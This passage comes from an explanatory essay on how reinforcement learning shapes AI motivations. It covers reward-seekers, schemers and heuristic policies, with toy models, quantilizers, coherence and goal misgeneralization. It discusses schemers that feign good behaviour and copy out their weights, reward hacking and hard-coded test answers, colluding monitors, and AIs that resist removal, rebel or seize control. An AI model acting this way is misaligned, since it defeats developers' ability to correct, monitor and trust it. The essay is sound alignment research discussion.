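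Under this model, several very different kinds of policy can earn the most reward. One is a fitness-seeker, which aims at being selected or at something that closely causes selection. The most familiar kind of fitness-seeker is a reward-seeker, which pursues high reward in training. Another kind of policy, an influence-seeker, cares about keeping its influence over the AI's behavior and would give up reward to keep it.

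A schemer wants something that comes after selection in the chain. If it wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, it needs power, and to get power it first needs the company to deploy it, so it behaves well in training. Mallen and Shlegeris think schemers may fall somewhat short of the maximum, because they have reasons to take risks, such as copying their weights out of the company's control, and might mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. A schemer's goal can also vary with context. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, rarely schemes, but does so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others.

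The remaining possibility is a kludge, a mixture of narrow or context-bound drives and rules that together earn high reward. A coding agent might write good code by habit, satisfy mistaken tests when it notices them, and flatter the reward model. Anthropic researchers produced a model that aimed to game its reward when coding but behaved well in chat. A kludge can also contain fixed routines without a goal. Turner and Pope expect something close to this from shard theory. Because a kludge can earn high reward, selecting hard for reward doesn't by itself rule out a policy that runs on heuristics.

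Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect fewer narrow drives. Each time the AI meets a new kind of task, it may lack a narrow drive that would do well there but still know what would score highly. Training then strengthens whatever led it to use that knowledge, such as a general interest in reward. They compare this to how language models learn. Training on a passage strengthens both the model's memory of that passage and its grasp of general patterns. The general patterns apply to many other passages, so training strengthens them far more overall.

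The comparison is good, but it depends on how varied the incentives are. A company might train on thousands of coding tasks and still use only a handful of reward functions. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that one drive per reward function might then be enough. By that standard, adding tasks broadens training only if some of them use different reward functions.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this argument into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is

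J = p · r + (1 − p) · l

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, r is its success rate when it does, and l is its success rate when it relies on local skill, meaning what it has learned about that particular environment.

Each of these lies between 0 and 1, so the model writes each as a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), of a number u that can take any value. This u is the log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. Training changes the log-odds in proportion to their effect on J. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating J gives these speeds:

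| Quantity | Speed of its log-odds |
|---|---|
| p, how often the model reasons about reward | p(1 − p)(r − l) |
| r, success with that reasoning | p · r(1 − r) |
| l, success with local skill | (1 − p) · l(1 − l) |

The full model multiplies the speed at which each skill improves by a constant for how quickly that skill can be learned. We can set both constants to 1. Reasoning about reward becomes more common only while it works better than local skill, and each skill improves faster the more the policy uses it.

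Suppose p = 0.01, r = 0.6 and l = 0.3. Reasoning about reward works twice as well, but the model does it in only one attempt in a hundred. The log-odds of p initially rise at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.00297, and those of local skill at 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2079, which is 70 times as fast. If we follow the equations forward, local skill catches up when p has risen only from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent. Reasoning about reward then becomes the worse option, and training makes it rarer.

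Now suppose the model trains on many such environments at once, and that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers completely between them while the skills do not transfer at all. Every environment then adds to the same p, while local skill has to grow separately in each one. With 70 environments, the two start growing at the same speed.

Reward-seeking needs more than an equal starting speed to get ahead, because p has much further to go. With 70 environments, p reaches a little over 2 percent before local skill catches up. Reward-seeking takes over at roughly 120 environments. If p starts at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it takes about ten times as many. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, in which the required number of environments forms a nearly straight line against the starting probability on a log-log plot.

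Its simulations of up to 10,000 environments, with varying skills and degrees of similarity, showed a similar pattern. The author had to rescale the distances between environments to make the results comparable, so the absolute numbers mean little. Reward-seeking can also win without an early advantage if the model gets better at it quickly enough.

The author warns against taking the details seriously. The equations treat reasoning about reward as a single habit that is either present or absent in an attempt, and they add up the effects of different environments. They also leave out any transfer between local skill and reward-directed attempts, which is clearly wrong for coding, because an agent that thinks about its tests still has to know how to program. The author says reward-seeking would be easier to reach if local skill also improved reward-directed attempts.

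The assumption about what carries over between tasks matters more. Programming skills learned on one project are useful on the next, and if we let them carry over in the model, the advantage of reward-seeking shrinks or disappears. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A reply suggested that the same is true of much of the abstract reasoning we want from a model. So varied training may favor general patterns without favoring an interest in reward in particular. It favors that interest only if reasoning about reward improves the score on average and carries over at least about as well as ordinary skill.

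Researchers could measure these things. *Physics of RL* suggests training small language models so that reasoning about reward helps them in certain environments, then checking how far the habit and the skills spread to others. The author thinks it would be hopeless to recover these quantities from existing large training runs.

### Where training starts and what it tries

Even if the most general motivation would earn the most reward, training may stop long before producing it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence and everything else that affects how likely a pattern is as the prior. Pretraining is a large part of that prior, since current language models still behave much like the text they learned from. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because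 they never tried them.

The other influences favor different motivations. A single motivation that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. But training may penalize slow reasoning, which would favor narrow drives, because they are quicker to use than reasoning about what will earn reward. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking fitness, so a simple count of possible motivations favors schemers. But a schemer also holds the thought that it should pursue reward only when this serves its real goal. If training never gives it a reason to act on that thought, the thought may gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker.

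These considerations seem hard to weight, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't try to. They also don't think selection rules out the motivations that developers intended. A helpful model may fall only slightly short of the best possible reward, and a few bad habits could close the gap. Developers can also narrow the gap by changing the training prompt to explicitly permit shortcuts that increase reward, so that a model can take them and still follow instructions.

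Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) gives a more precise account of starting points. In its simplest model, the average update to an action's score is again the action's probability times its advantage. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, so the one that starts out more common gets the larger update and pulls further ahead.

Geodesic also considers an AI that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but can always get full reward by cheating. Suppose it attempts an honest solution half the time, cheats 5 percent of the time and otherwise fails. Its average reward is 0.45. The update for each behavior is its frequency times the difference between its expected reward and that average. This gives 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 for honest work and 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275 for cheating, so honest work gains about six times as fast. But once the AI works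 honestly 95 percent of the time and cheats the other 5 percent, its average reward is 0.81, slightly more than the 0.8 that honest work earns. The update for honest work is now negative, and cheating starts to replace it. In this model, a good starting point delays cheating, but enough training still produces it.

But when an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking lead to exactly the same actions in training, neither has an advantage, so more training can't correct a bad start. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different starting mixtures looked identical on the training task but behaved differently off-distribution. Chance also matters when training uses small samples, because a few early attempts can decide which way of thinking prevails.

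These examples involve a single task and very few options, and Geodesic doesn't present them as evidence about language models. But they suggest that Christiano's argument is strongest where thinking about reward earns the model extra reward. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the model was like beforehand.

Mallen and Shlegeris's model also works less well when the order of events matters a great deal. If developers catch and penalize a crude form of cheating early on, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Long reasoning could also lead an AI to preferences that have little to do with what training selected. In such cases, knowing which motivation would have earned the most reward doesn't help much to predict the AI's actual motivation.

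### Fitness-seekers and schemers compared

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) examines how dangerous the different general motivations would be. Reward-seekers should at least be noticeable at first. Developers could run what the paper calls honest tests, in which they truthfully offer an AI high reward for harmful or useless behavior. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train the behavior away. An influence-seeker or a competent schemer would refuse, to stay in use. However, the test works only if the AI believes the offer, and a reward-seeker might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt and punish it.

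Reward-seekers may also be easier to use as monitors. If a company has one copy of a model check the work of another, a copy that cares only about its own reward has no reason to cover up the other's misbehavior, whereas two copies of a schemer may share a goal and work together. The reward-seeker's advantage would fade once the misbehavior was too subtle for developers to recognize, since the monitor could no longer expect a reward for reporting it.

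How much harm a reward-seeker might do depends partly on what it regards as an episode, the stretch of activity that shares one reward. If it gets its reward after a short coding task, it has little opportunity to seize power first. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking control of the reward might be its best strategy. Redwood Research describes an even narrower policy that cares only about the return on its current action:

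Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Such a policy could hardly take over the world in one action, so its actions at many steps would have to work together, and at each step it might leave the risky part to other steps. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because once the policy was in control, it could reward the actions taken at other steps while giving up almost nothing.

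An influence-seeker is harder to detect and remove. It usually cares about a shorter period than a schemer does, such as the current deployment, but total power would guarantee that nobody could ever remove it. Redwood Research therefore considers it quite likely to take over if it becomes capable enough. A policy that mostly wants reward may also have a weak interest in long-term power. This is worrying too, because the policy could undermine its developers whenever it would lose little reward by doing so, and its interest in power might outweigh its desire for reward if it had time to reflect on its goals.

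The most serious problem may come from trying to fix a reward-seeker. Developers who find one will probably keep training until their tests stop finding anything wrong. That could produce a helpful model, but also a reward-seeker that no longer trusts honest tests, an influence-seeker, or a schemer. A company that repeatedly finds misalignment would have to deploy the model anyway, train away the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. Whether noticing a reward-seeker leads to a safe model therefore depends on how developers respond.

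Researchers disagree about how close current models are to pursuing reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that models routinely hard-code the expected answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems with their work. It calls this misbehavior somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. But Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025) argues that different motives can produce the same behavior, and that even written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous. Measuring the motive requires changing what a model believes its grader wants, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) sets out to do.

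Redwood Research doesn't count a habit such as hard-coding the answers to incorrect tests as fitness-seeking. It suspects that policies with only such habits are less dangerous than fitness-seeking ones, because they are less ambitious and their behavior is more likely to break down in unfamiliar circumstances.

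## The case that heuristic policies are safer when conditions change

In unfamiliar conditions, a policy that loses its competence may do less damage than one that keeps competently pursuing the wrong goal. Several different arguments support this conclusion, and "safer" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

A policy might be safer because its failures do less harm, are easier to stop, or are easier to predict. It can have one of these advantages without the others. A delivery robot that sometimes drives into ponds does little harm each time, even if nobody can predict which pond it will drive into next. An agent that accepts every bribe is easy to predict, but it could do enormous harm.

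### Searching for errors

Any score that a policy maximizes will be wrong about some actions, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Suppose an AI has to choose among 1,000 plans, and each plan's score U is its true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

Let the value V and the error X be independent, each following a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan scores about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score, and the plan's true value is about 2.3.

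Now suppose the AI picks a plan at random from the top tenth. These plans average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 2.5 and a true value of about 1.24. The score overstates the plan's value by less than it does for the maximizer's plan, but the plan is worth only about half as much, so maximizing is better in this example.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring plans, as a safer alternative to maximizers. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximizer whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of plans is at most ten times as likely to pick any given plan as it would be if it chose at random from all of them. If one plan in a million would crash the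 market, this quantilizer picks it at most once in 100,000 times, while a maximizer picks it whenever it has the highest score.

The maximizer loses its advantage if a few errors are huge. Suppose a bug adds 100 points to the score of one of the 1,000 plans, regardless of that plan's true value. The maximizer then chooses that plan, whose true value averages 0. A random pick from the top 100 is that plan only 1% of the time, and still has an average true value of about 1.23.

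Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version of this. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding some large number x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Consider only the plans that score at least t, and keep raising t. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

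Extremely hard selection then does no better than choosing a plan at random. But if the errors are independent with light enough tails, and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value rises without limit as selection becomes more extreme.

The best objection to the argument is that real errors may be light-tailed, which is the harmless kind. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two reward models, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found only small gains.

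However, light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed, and the errors are probably not independent of true value. Suppose errors are normally distributed but affect only plans with a true value between −1 and 1. If those errors are large enough, the highest scores will come from mediocre plans with lucky errors, and extreme selection will leave the average true value near 1. An AI that can manipulate whoever scores its plans could also create errors much larger than any in random samples.

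A heuristic policy may have a similar advantage, even though it doesn't choose at random, because it doesn't search for the highest score. Defenders of shard theory illustrate this with two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. The second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near him, so he starts hanging around the gym. As he gets cleverer, he will find more flaws like this in her judgment, while the child who wants to work hard has no reason to look for them.

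The child who wants to work hard still compares plans, and will sometimes choose one because he has overrated it. The defenders reply that someone who understands this risk can avoid searches that are likely to fool him. That protects the child's own aims, but an AI whose aims differ from its developers' may avoid fooling itself and still do something they would hate. Limiting the search also helps little if most of the high-scoring plans are dangerous.

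This argument supports the claim that heuristic policies do less harm, if the worst errors are rare and an AI has to search hard to find them. It doesn't show that the harm is easier to foresee. If anything, a maximizer's choice is easier to predict than a random one.

### Satisfying a drive

Redwood Research's 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, suggests that developers could give an AI the harmless things it wants, so that it has less reason to go behind their backs. It compares these wants to hunger, which a meal takes away for a few hours. A hungry person can still be good as long as food is available, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise, so most stable societies try to give people honest ways to get food.

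Developers can satisfy an AI's drives more easily when those drives are tied to a particular context. If an AI wants a high score on its current task, developers can just give it the score. If it also wants them to calculate a training update from that score, they can do so without ever deploying the updated model. But they can't fully satisfy an AI that wants as much of something as possible, everywhere and forever.

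Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 percent chance of the cheap thing it wants most, and adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. During deployment, they make that payment after every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control.

Suppose getting what it wants most is worth 1 to the AI, and getting caught is worth 0. If the developers' promise is worth 0.99 when kept, and the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance they will keep it, cooperation is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The AI would then rebel only if it thought it had at least an 89 percent chance of success. If ordinary work gave it only 0.3 of what it wanted, a 31 percent chance would be enough.

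By the same calculation, the plan could fail. An AI that thinks the promise has only a 50 percent chance of being kept would rebel if it had even odds of success, and a very capable AI might be almost certain of success. The calculation also leaves out the AI's other goals. If its motives are 90 percent drives that are easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambition for power, satisfying the drives could leave ambition as the main influence on its behavior, though the AI would still have a payment to lose. Similarly, people who deeply oppose their rulers have more energy to organize a rebellion when they are well fed.

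A satisfied AI might also work less hard. The desire for reward may keep a coding agent going after its code has failed the tests ten times. Redwood Research compares this to training a dog. A hungry dog may obey better than a well-fed one while the trainer controls the food, but worse when it is out of the trainer's sight or has found a spilled bag of food. Developers want AIs to do safety research that people can't easily check, which is more like having the dog out of sight. So they might get better research from an AI that isn't thinking about its score.

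It may be hard to find out what an AI wants. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

The argument doesn't neatly separate heuristic policies from maximizers. The drive that Redwood Research most hopes to satisfy is a desire for reward, and a policy with that desire could be a reward-seeker. Some cheating will probably also be pure habit. A guaranteed reward wouldn't stop an agent that copies test answers automatically, because the agent isn't acting on a desire that the reward could satisfy. The argument depends on whether a policy's drives have limits. A kludge, with its mixture of narrow drives and rules, may well have only limited drives, but so may a reward-seeker that cares only about its current task.

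For policies like these, the argument mainly supports the claim that people can stop the harm more easily. An AI that gains little by resisting its developers is more likely to let them correct it or shut it down. If it trusts their offer, it also has a reason to tell them what it wants, which could help them foresee trouble.

### Drives that get in each other's way

Unsatisfied drives may still do only limited harm if they interfere with one another. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that fears of an AI takeover usually assume that a very intelligent system will also be very coherent, meaning its behavior serves one consistent set of goals. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. An AI with conflicting drives would waste much of its ability in the same way. He therefore expected AI failures to look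 more like industrial accidents than a takeover.

For example, a factory agent might have one drive to ship orders early and another to keep the machines spotless. In an unusually busy week, it might speed up the production line, stop it for cleaning and then speed it up again. It could ruin a lot of goods, but it would be poorly suited to carrying out a secret plan over several months.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the link between intelligence and coherence in a small survey of acquaintances who had studied neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 organisms, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by how well each entity's behavior fits the pursuit of a single goal. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

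This is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledged. The people ranking coherence often disagreed, and they may have ranked simple things highly just because simple behavior is easy to describe. One critic observed that an oak tree may seem coherent, but it won't pull a lever to get water when it is dry. In 2026, researchers measured inconsistency in AI models' errors instead of relying on such impressions.

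A system can also become more dangerous even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If total ability rises from 100 to 300 while the coherent share falls from 60 to 40 percent, effective ability doubles from 60 to 120.

Critics' most convincing reply is that people are inconsistent but still have far more power over the world than any other animal. An AI about as coherent as a person might be coherent enough to take over. Developers also have commercial reasons to make their systems more coherent, because an agent that keeps undoing its own work will fail at long tasks. The argument that heuristic policies are safer is therefore strongest for policies whose drives still conflict after training, and these conflicts are likely to appear in unfamiliar conditions.

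If two systems have equal total ability, the less coherent one should usually do less harm. Sohl-Dickstein added that incoherence is unlikely to surprise people, because it would be obvious throughout development, whereas a coherent system with slightly wrong goals might seem cooperative until it had a chance to act on them. But developers can't predict a system's next accident just from knowing that it is accident-prone. Industrial accidents can also kill thousands of people, so an incoherent system could do a great deal of harm even if it did less than a takeover would.

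### Tradeoffs learned from what people reward

Competing drives can also be useful if a policy has learned from experience how to balance them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that has both a task and a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked for a document might have to decide whether to send or withhold it. Many copies of the assistant face the same request, and the environment then rewards either sending or withholding, with the same action rewarded for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies in the next generation, and the others produce none.

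Suppose the environment rewards sending 80 percent of the time. A single copy does best by always sending the document. But if all copies do that, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards withholding. If a share f of the copies sends the document, the population grows by a factor of mf when sending is right and m(1 − f) when withholding is right. With p as the probability that sending is right, the long-run growth rate is

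log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The population's growth is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = p. The fastest-growing population therefore sends the document 80 percent of the time. Its copies earn a reward only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, so the policy that spreads fastest in this model doesn't maximize each copy's expected reward.

Brennan and colleagues then compared a policy with fixed weights to one that learns. The fixed-weight policy performs the task with probability

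f = σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)

Here u_T is how valuable the task is, u_C is how serious breaking the rule would be, θ_T and θ_C are constant weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. This policy is a softened maximizer, which usually takes the action with the higher weighted score. If θ_T is above zero, a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule. In the simulated environment, people never reward the task when u_C is 2 or more. But when u_C is 2.5, the policy with the best constant weights (θ_T = 2.18 and θ_C = 2.98) still breaks the rule more than half the time once u_T exceeds 3.4.

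The learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task k of those times, and it starts with no leaning either way, it performs the task with probability

f = (1 + k)/(2 + n)

After 139 encounters in which nobody rewarded the task, the formula gives 1/141, or about 0.7 percent. Making the task more valuable doesn't make the policy more likely to break the rule, because the formula doesn't include the task's value. Where people sometimes reward each action, the policy's choices gradually come to match how often people reward them. After 20,000 generations across 144 situations, the policy's growth rate was 0.005 below the best possible, compared with 0.074 below for the best fixed weights.

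A count of how often people reward an action works as a heuristic because it responds to the situation without calculating what the action will achieve. It supports the claim that harm from heuristic policies is easier to foresee, since developers who know the count can predict how often a well-trained policy will take the action, at least in familiar situations. They can also test whether the policy will break a rule for a valuable enough task by making the task more valuable while keeping the rule the same.

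New situations are the main difficulty because the counting rule has no past cases to count, so it falls back on its starting probability of 50 percent. When u_C is 2.5 and u_T is 3.25, slightly above the highest value in training, the fixed-weight policy breaks the rule about 41 percent of the time, so the learned policy does worse. A version that averages over similar situations can keep the rate close to zero, but only if it correctly identifies which situations are similar.

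The result also depends on the training method. Small neural networks came close to human tradeoffs only if they learned to predict which action people would reward and kept revisiting their whole history. Networks trained with REINFORCE learned to take the more often rewarded action every time. At a u_C of 2.5, they never broke the rule within the range of training. When u_T was twice its highest training value, they broke it with a probability of 0.69 or 0.83, depending on whether they had revisited old experience. The comparable prediction networks broke it with a probability of less than 0.1. Most language-model agents learn by reinforcement, so we can't assume they have the counting rule's advantages.

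The model also leaves out the important possibility that agents could manipulate the people who evaluate them. If each copy faced its own independent verdict, always performing the task would be the best policy for the population too. And how well an agent does by learning what people reward depends on how good those people's judgment is.

Brennan and colleagues warn that later training can undo what a policy has learned. Suppose people have rewarded withholding a certain document N times, and developers then put the policy in a sandbox, a training environment that rewards only finishing the task. After n rounds there, the policy sends the document with probability

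f = (1 + n)/(2 + N + n)

If N is 100, it takes 100 rounds before at least half the copies break the rule. But an evaluator who checks one copy each round will probably see a violation within 12 rounds. If N is 1,000, these numbers rise to 1,000 and 37. Ten times as much experience therefore delays the full reversal tenfold, but the first violation only about threefold. With many copies running at once, the first violation comes even sooner.

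Policies that forget are much more vulnerable. If each new experience moves the probability a tenth of the way toward the latest verdict, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse any amount of earlier learning. Prediction networks that trained only on their newest experience broke the rule more than 97 percent of the time after an average of 3.5 sandbox rounds per situation. To prevent this, developers can keep rewarding good conduct in later training, or build in a strict prohibition on actions they are sure people would never approve of. The policy can't unlearn such a prohibition, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

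## The case that heuristic policies fail in less predictable ways

An observer can often predict the outcome a competent maximizer will reach without being able to predict its individual actions. In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Suppose a casual player has a one-in-three chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in 10¹⁹, but the casual player can still be quite sure that Kasparov will win. That prediction is informative because it rules out a vast number of final positions.

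Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you expect to arrive, and you would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took different roads. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

An adaptation executer is harder to predict than an objective maximizer because you have to know what triggers each heuristic and whether the trigger will be present. A driver who had only learned "left at the church, then right at the gas station" would reach the airport every day until someone demolished the church. You couldn't then predict where the driver would go just from knowing that the route used to lead to the airport.

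Some heuristics have predictable results. A thermostat follows a simple rule, and you can predict the temperature of the room better than you can predict when the heating will come on. But if someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. To foresee this, you have to know that the thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor, not just that it normally keeps the room at 20 degrees.

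### Counting triggers

Suppose a policy responds to 20 features of its situation, each either present or absent. They can occur in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If training covers 10,000 of these, it leaves out more than 99 percent. At one test per second, developers could still check every combination in about 12 days. With 40 features, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and checking them all would take roughly 35,000 years.

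These numbers can exaggerate the problem. If each feature simply added a fixed amount to the policy's tendency to act, 21 exact measurements would be enough to predict every combination: one with no features present and one with each feature alone. Chapman's block-copying program handled about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and anyone who understood its small circuit could have predicted its action in any of them.

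Failures are hard to predict when heuristics interact. A delivery robot might speed up when it is late and use the sidewalk when the road is blocked. Each behavior might be tolerable alone, but a late robot on a blocked road would speed down the sidewalk. Developers who tested lateness and blocked roads separately could easily miss this.

Training also doesn't sample the combinations evenly. Suppose the 20 features form ten pairs, and in training the two features in a pair are always both present or both absent. Training can then reach at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, however long it runs. If one feature of a pair appears without the other after deployment, the policy's behavior depends on which of the two it learned to use, and its training record contains no information about which one that is.

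### Maximizers with unknown objectives

The chess prediction works because everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win. Developers know an AI system's training objective, but the system may be pursuing something else. A reward-seeker, an influence-seeker and a schemer can all behave well in training and pursue different goals afterward. If you know only that a policy is a competent maximizer, you can predict that it will probably achieve its goal, but you can't predict much about the outcome without knowing what the goal is.

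Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the chess argument to superintelligent AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which will beat any human even though we can't predict its moves. They think we can be equally confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, whatever strategy it chose, so being able to predict the outcome doesn't make the AI any safer.

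Even if you know what an agent is trying to achieve, you may not be able to predict how it will do it. You can predict that your friend will get you to the airport without knowing whether they will run a red light on the way. Similarly, knowing that a trading system maximizes profit wouldn't tell you whether it would crash the market to do so.

A maximizer is therefore easier to predict than a heuristic policy only if its objective is known, and only for outcomes that the objective covers. A pure reward-seeker might meet both conditions in Redwood Research's honest tests, where developers could predict that it would accept their offer.

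### Animals in new surroundings

Biologists have found many responses whose triggers nobody would have guessed from the responses' function. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial object that sets off a response more strongly than the natural object. In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones.

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were shiny and brown, like the females, and had small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. A biologist could hardly have predicted this from knowing only that mating serves reproduction, but might have predicted it after learning which colors and textures attract the males and seeing a bottle.

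Reviews of evolutionary traps, including one by Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues in 2002 and another by Bruce Robertson and colleagues in 2013, attribute such cases to a mismatch between a cue and what it used to indicate. Biologists can therefore look for warning signs, such as a new object that carries an old cue in a stronger form. But they have to know which cue the animal uses, and they may learn that only after the animal has fallen into the trap.

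Simple rules can also go wrong when many animals follow them together. Ants that follow one another usually find their way, but sometimes a group gets stuck walking in a circle, called a death spiral. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's 2020 essay *Malign generalization without internal search* gave this as an example of a failure that is far from obvious given the ants' basic behavior.

### Competent failure without a search

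Barnett argued that a policy can cause harm without any internal search for ways to achieve an objective. He was responding to a common worry that training might produce an AI that runs such a search for the wrong objective. His example is an agent that repeatedly classifies the state of the world, looks up the routine for that state and carries it out, without ever ranking actions by their results.

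Suppose developers train an agent like this to land a spacecraft in a simulator. A patch of ground counts as a landing pad if it lies between two flags, but every pad in training also happens to be red. The agent might learn these rules:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

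After deployment, the craft encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, and flies competently to the crater. Barnett later added the example of a lunar vehicle that drives into a red crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions. Researchers now usually call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system in situations unlike its training acts competently toward something other than what the reward was meant to teach.

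Barnett points out that the lander located the red ground perfectly well. Its rules don't refer to landing pads, so knowing more about the pads wouldn't lead it to correct its course. The lander also keeps all its flying skill, which weakens the hope that a heuristic policy will just become incompetent in unfamiliar conditions.

A more advanced agent could have the same structure. Barnett imagines one with routines for proving theorems or computing the fastest route to Paris. Some of these routines would use search, but the rules for choosing among them would not, and those rules could cause the failure.

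Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that this was still optimization, with a lookup to select the objective. He suspected that an agent needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite unsure. Barnett answered that we can describe anything, even a calculator, as maximizing something, and that a tool designed to find an objective inside the network would fail on an agent like the lander.

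Hubinger also thought that fixed rules would be fairly easy to interpret. He worried more about an agent whose rules depend on the results of its own searches, perhaps through many layers. He is right about the lander, since anyone who reads its three rules can see that it will fly to the red crater. But a neural network doesn't come with a list of its rules. If one controlled the lander, developers who only watched it land on red pads couldn't tell whether it was using the color or the flags.

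### What a trained mind ends up wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument from triggers to goals. They expect AI companies to keep training larger systems until one is smart and persistent, with aims that grew out of a mess of shallow heuristics. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that such an AI would steer toward something that seems pointless and alien to people, causing human extinction as a side effect.

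Their main analogy is evolution. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases it as the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. For example, someone watching early humans could hardly have foreseen that their descendants would use contraception or enjoy ice cream and sucralose.

One reason is that selection shapes desires only indirectly. It gave people a liking for sweetness rather than for energy, and they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy, once they had enough control over their food. AI Frontiers compares this to an AI that developers train to be helpful by rewarding it when people express approval. With more power, the AI might drug people to make them express happiness. It might also have developed some stranger preference, best satisfied by something that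 resembles human flourishing as little as sucralose resembles food.

The book imagines aliens who study human evolution and try to predict what people will like to eat. The aliens know that people need sugar, fat and salt, so they might predict bear fat with honey and salt flakes instead of ice cream. A blogger tried this combination and wrote about it in *And it was surprisingly good*. About ten people at a writing retreat tasted it, and six filled out a survey. They gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10, the same as their average for ice cream.

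As the blogger acknowledges, the sample was tiny and consisted of people who had chosen to eat bear fat. Yudkowsky replied that the snack is not popular in supermarkets. Another commenter argued that the aliens could have predicted this too, by considering that cattle are easier to farm than bears and that cream is easier to digest in large amounts than pure fat. Others objected that such explanations are much easier to find once you know the answer, which is a good reason not to give them too much weight.

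The imaginary aliens roughly predicted which kinds of food people would enjoy, but not which specific foods people would mass-produce. Whether a partial prediction is good enough depends on its use. In chess, it doesn't matter which winning position Kasparov reaches. A company building an AI might also be satisfied with knowing the general kind of thing the AI will want, if everything of that kind is harmless.

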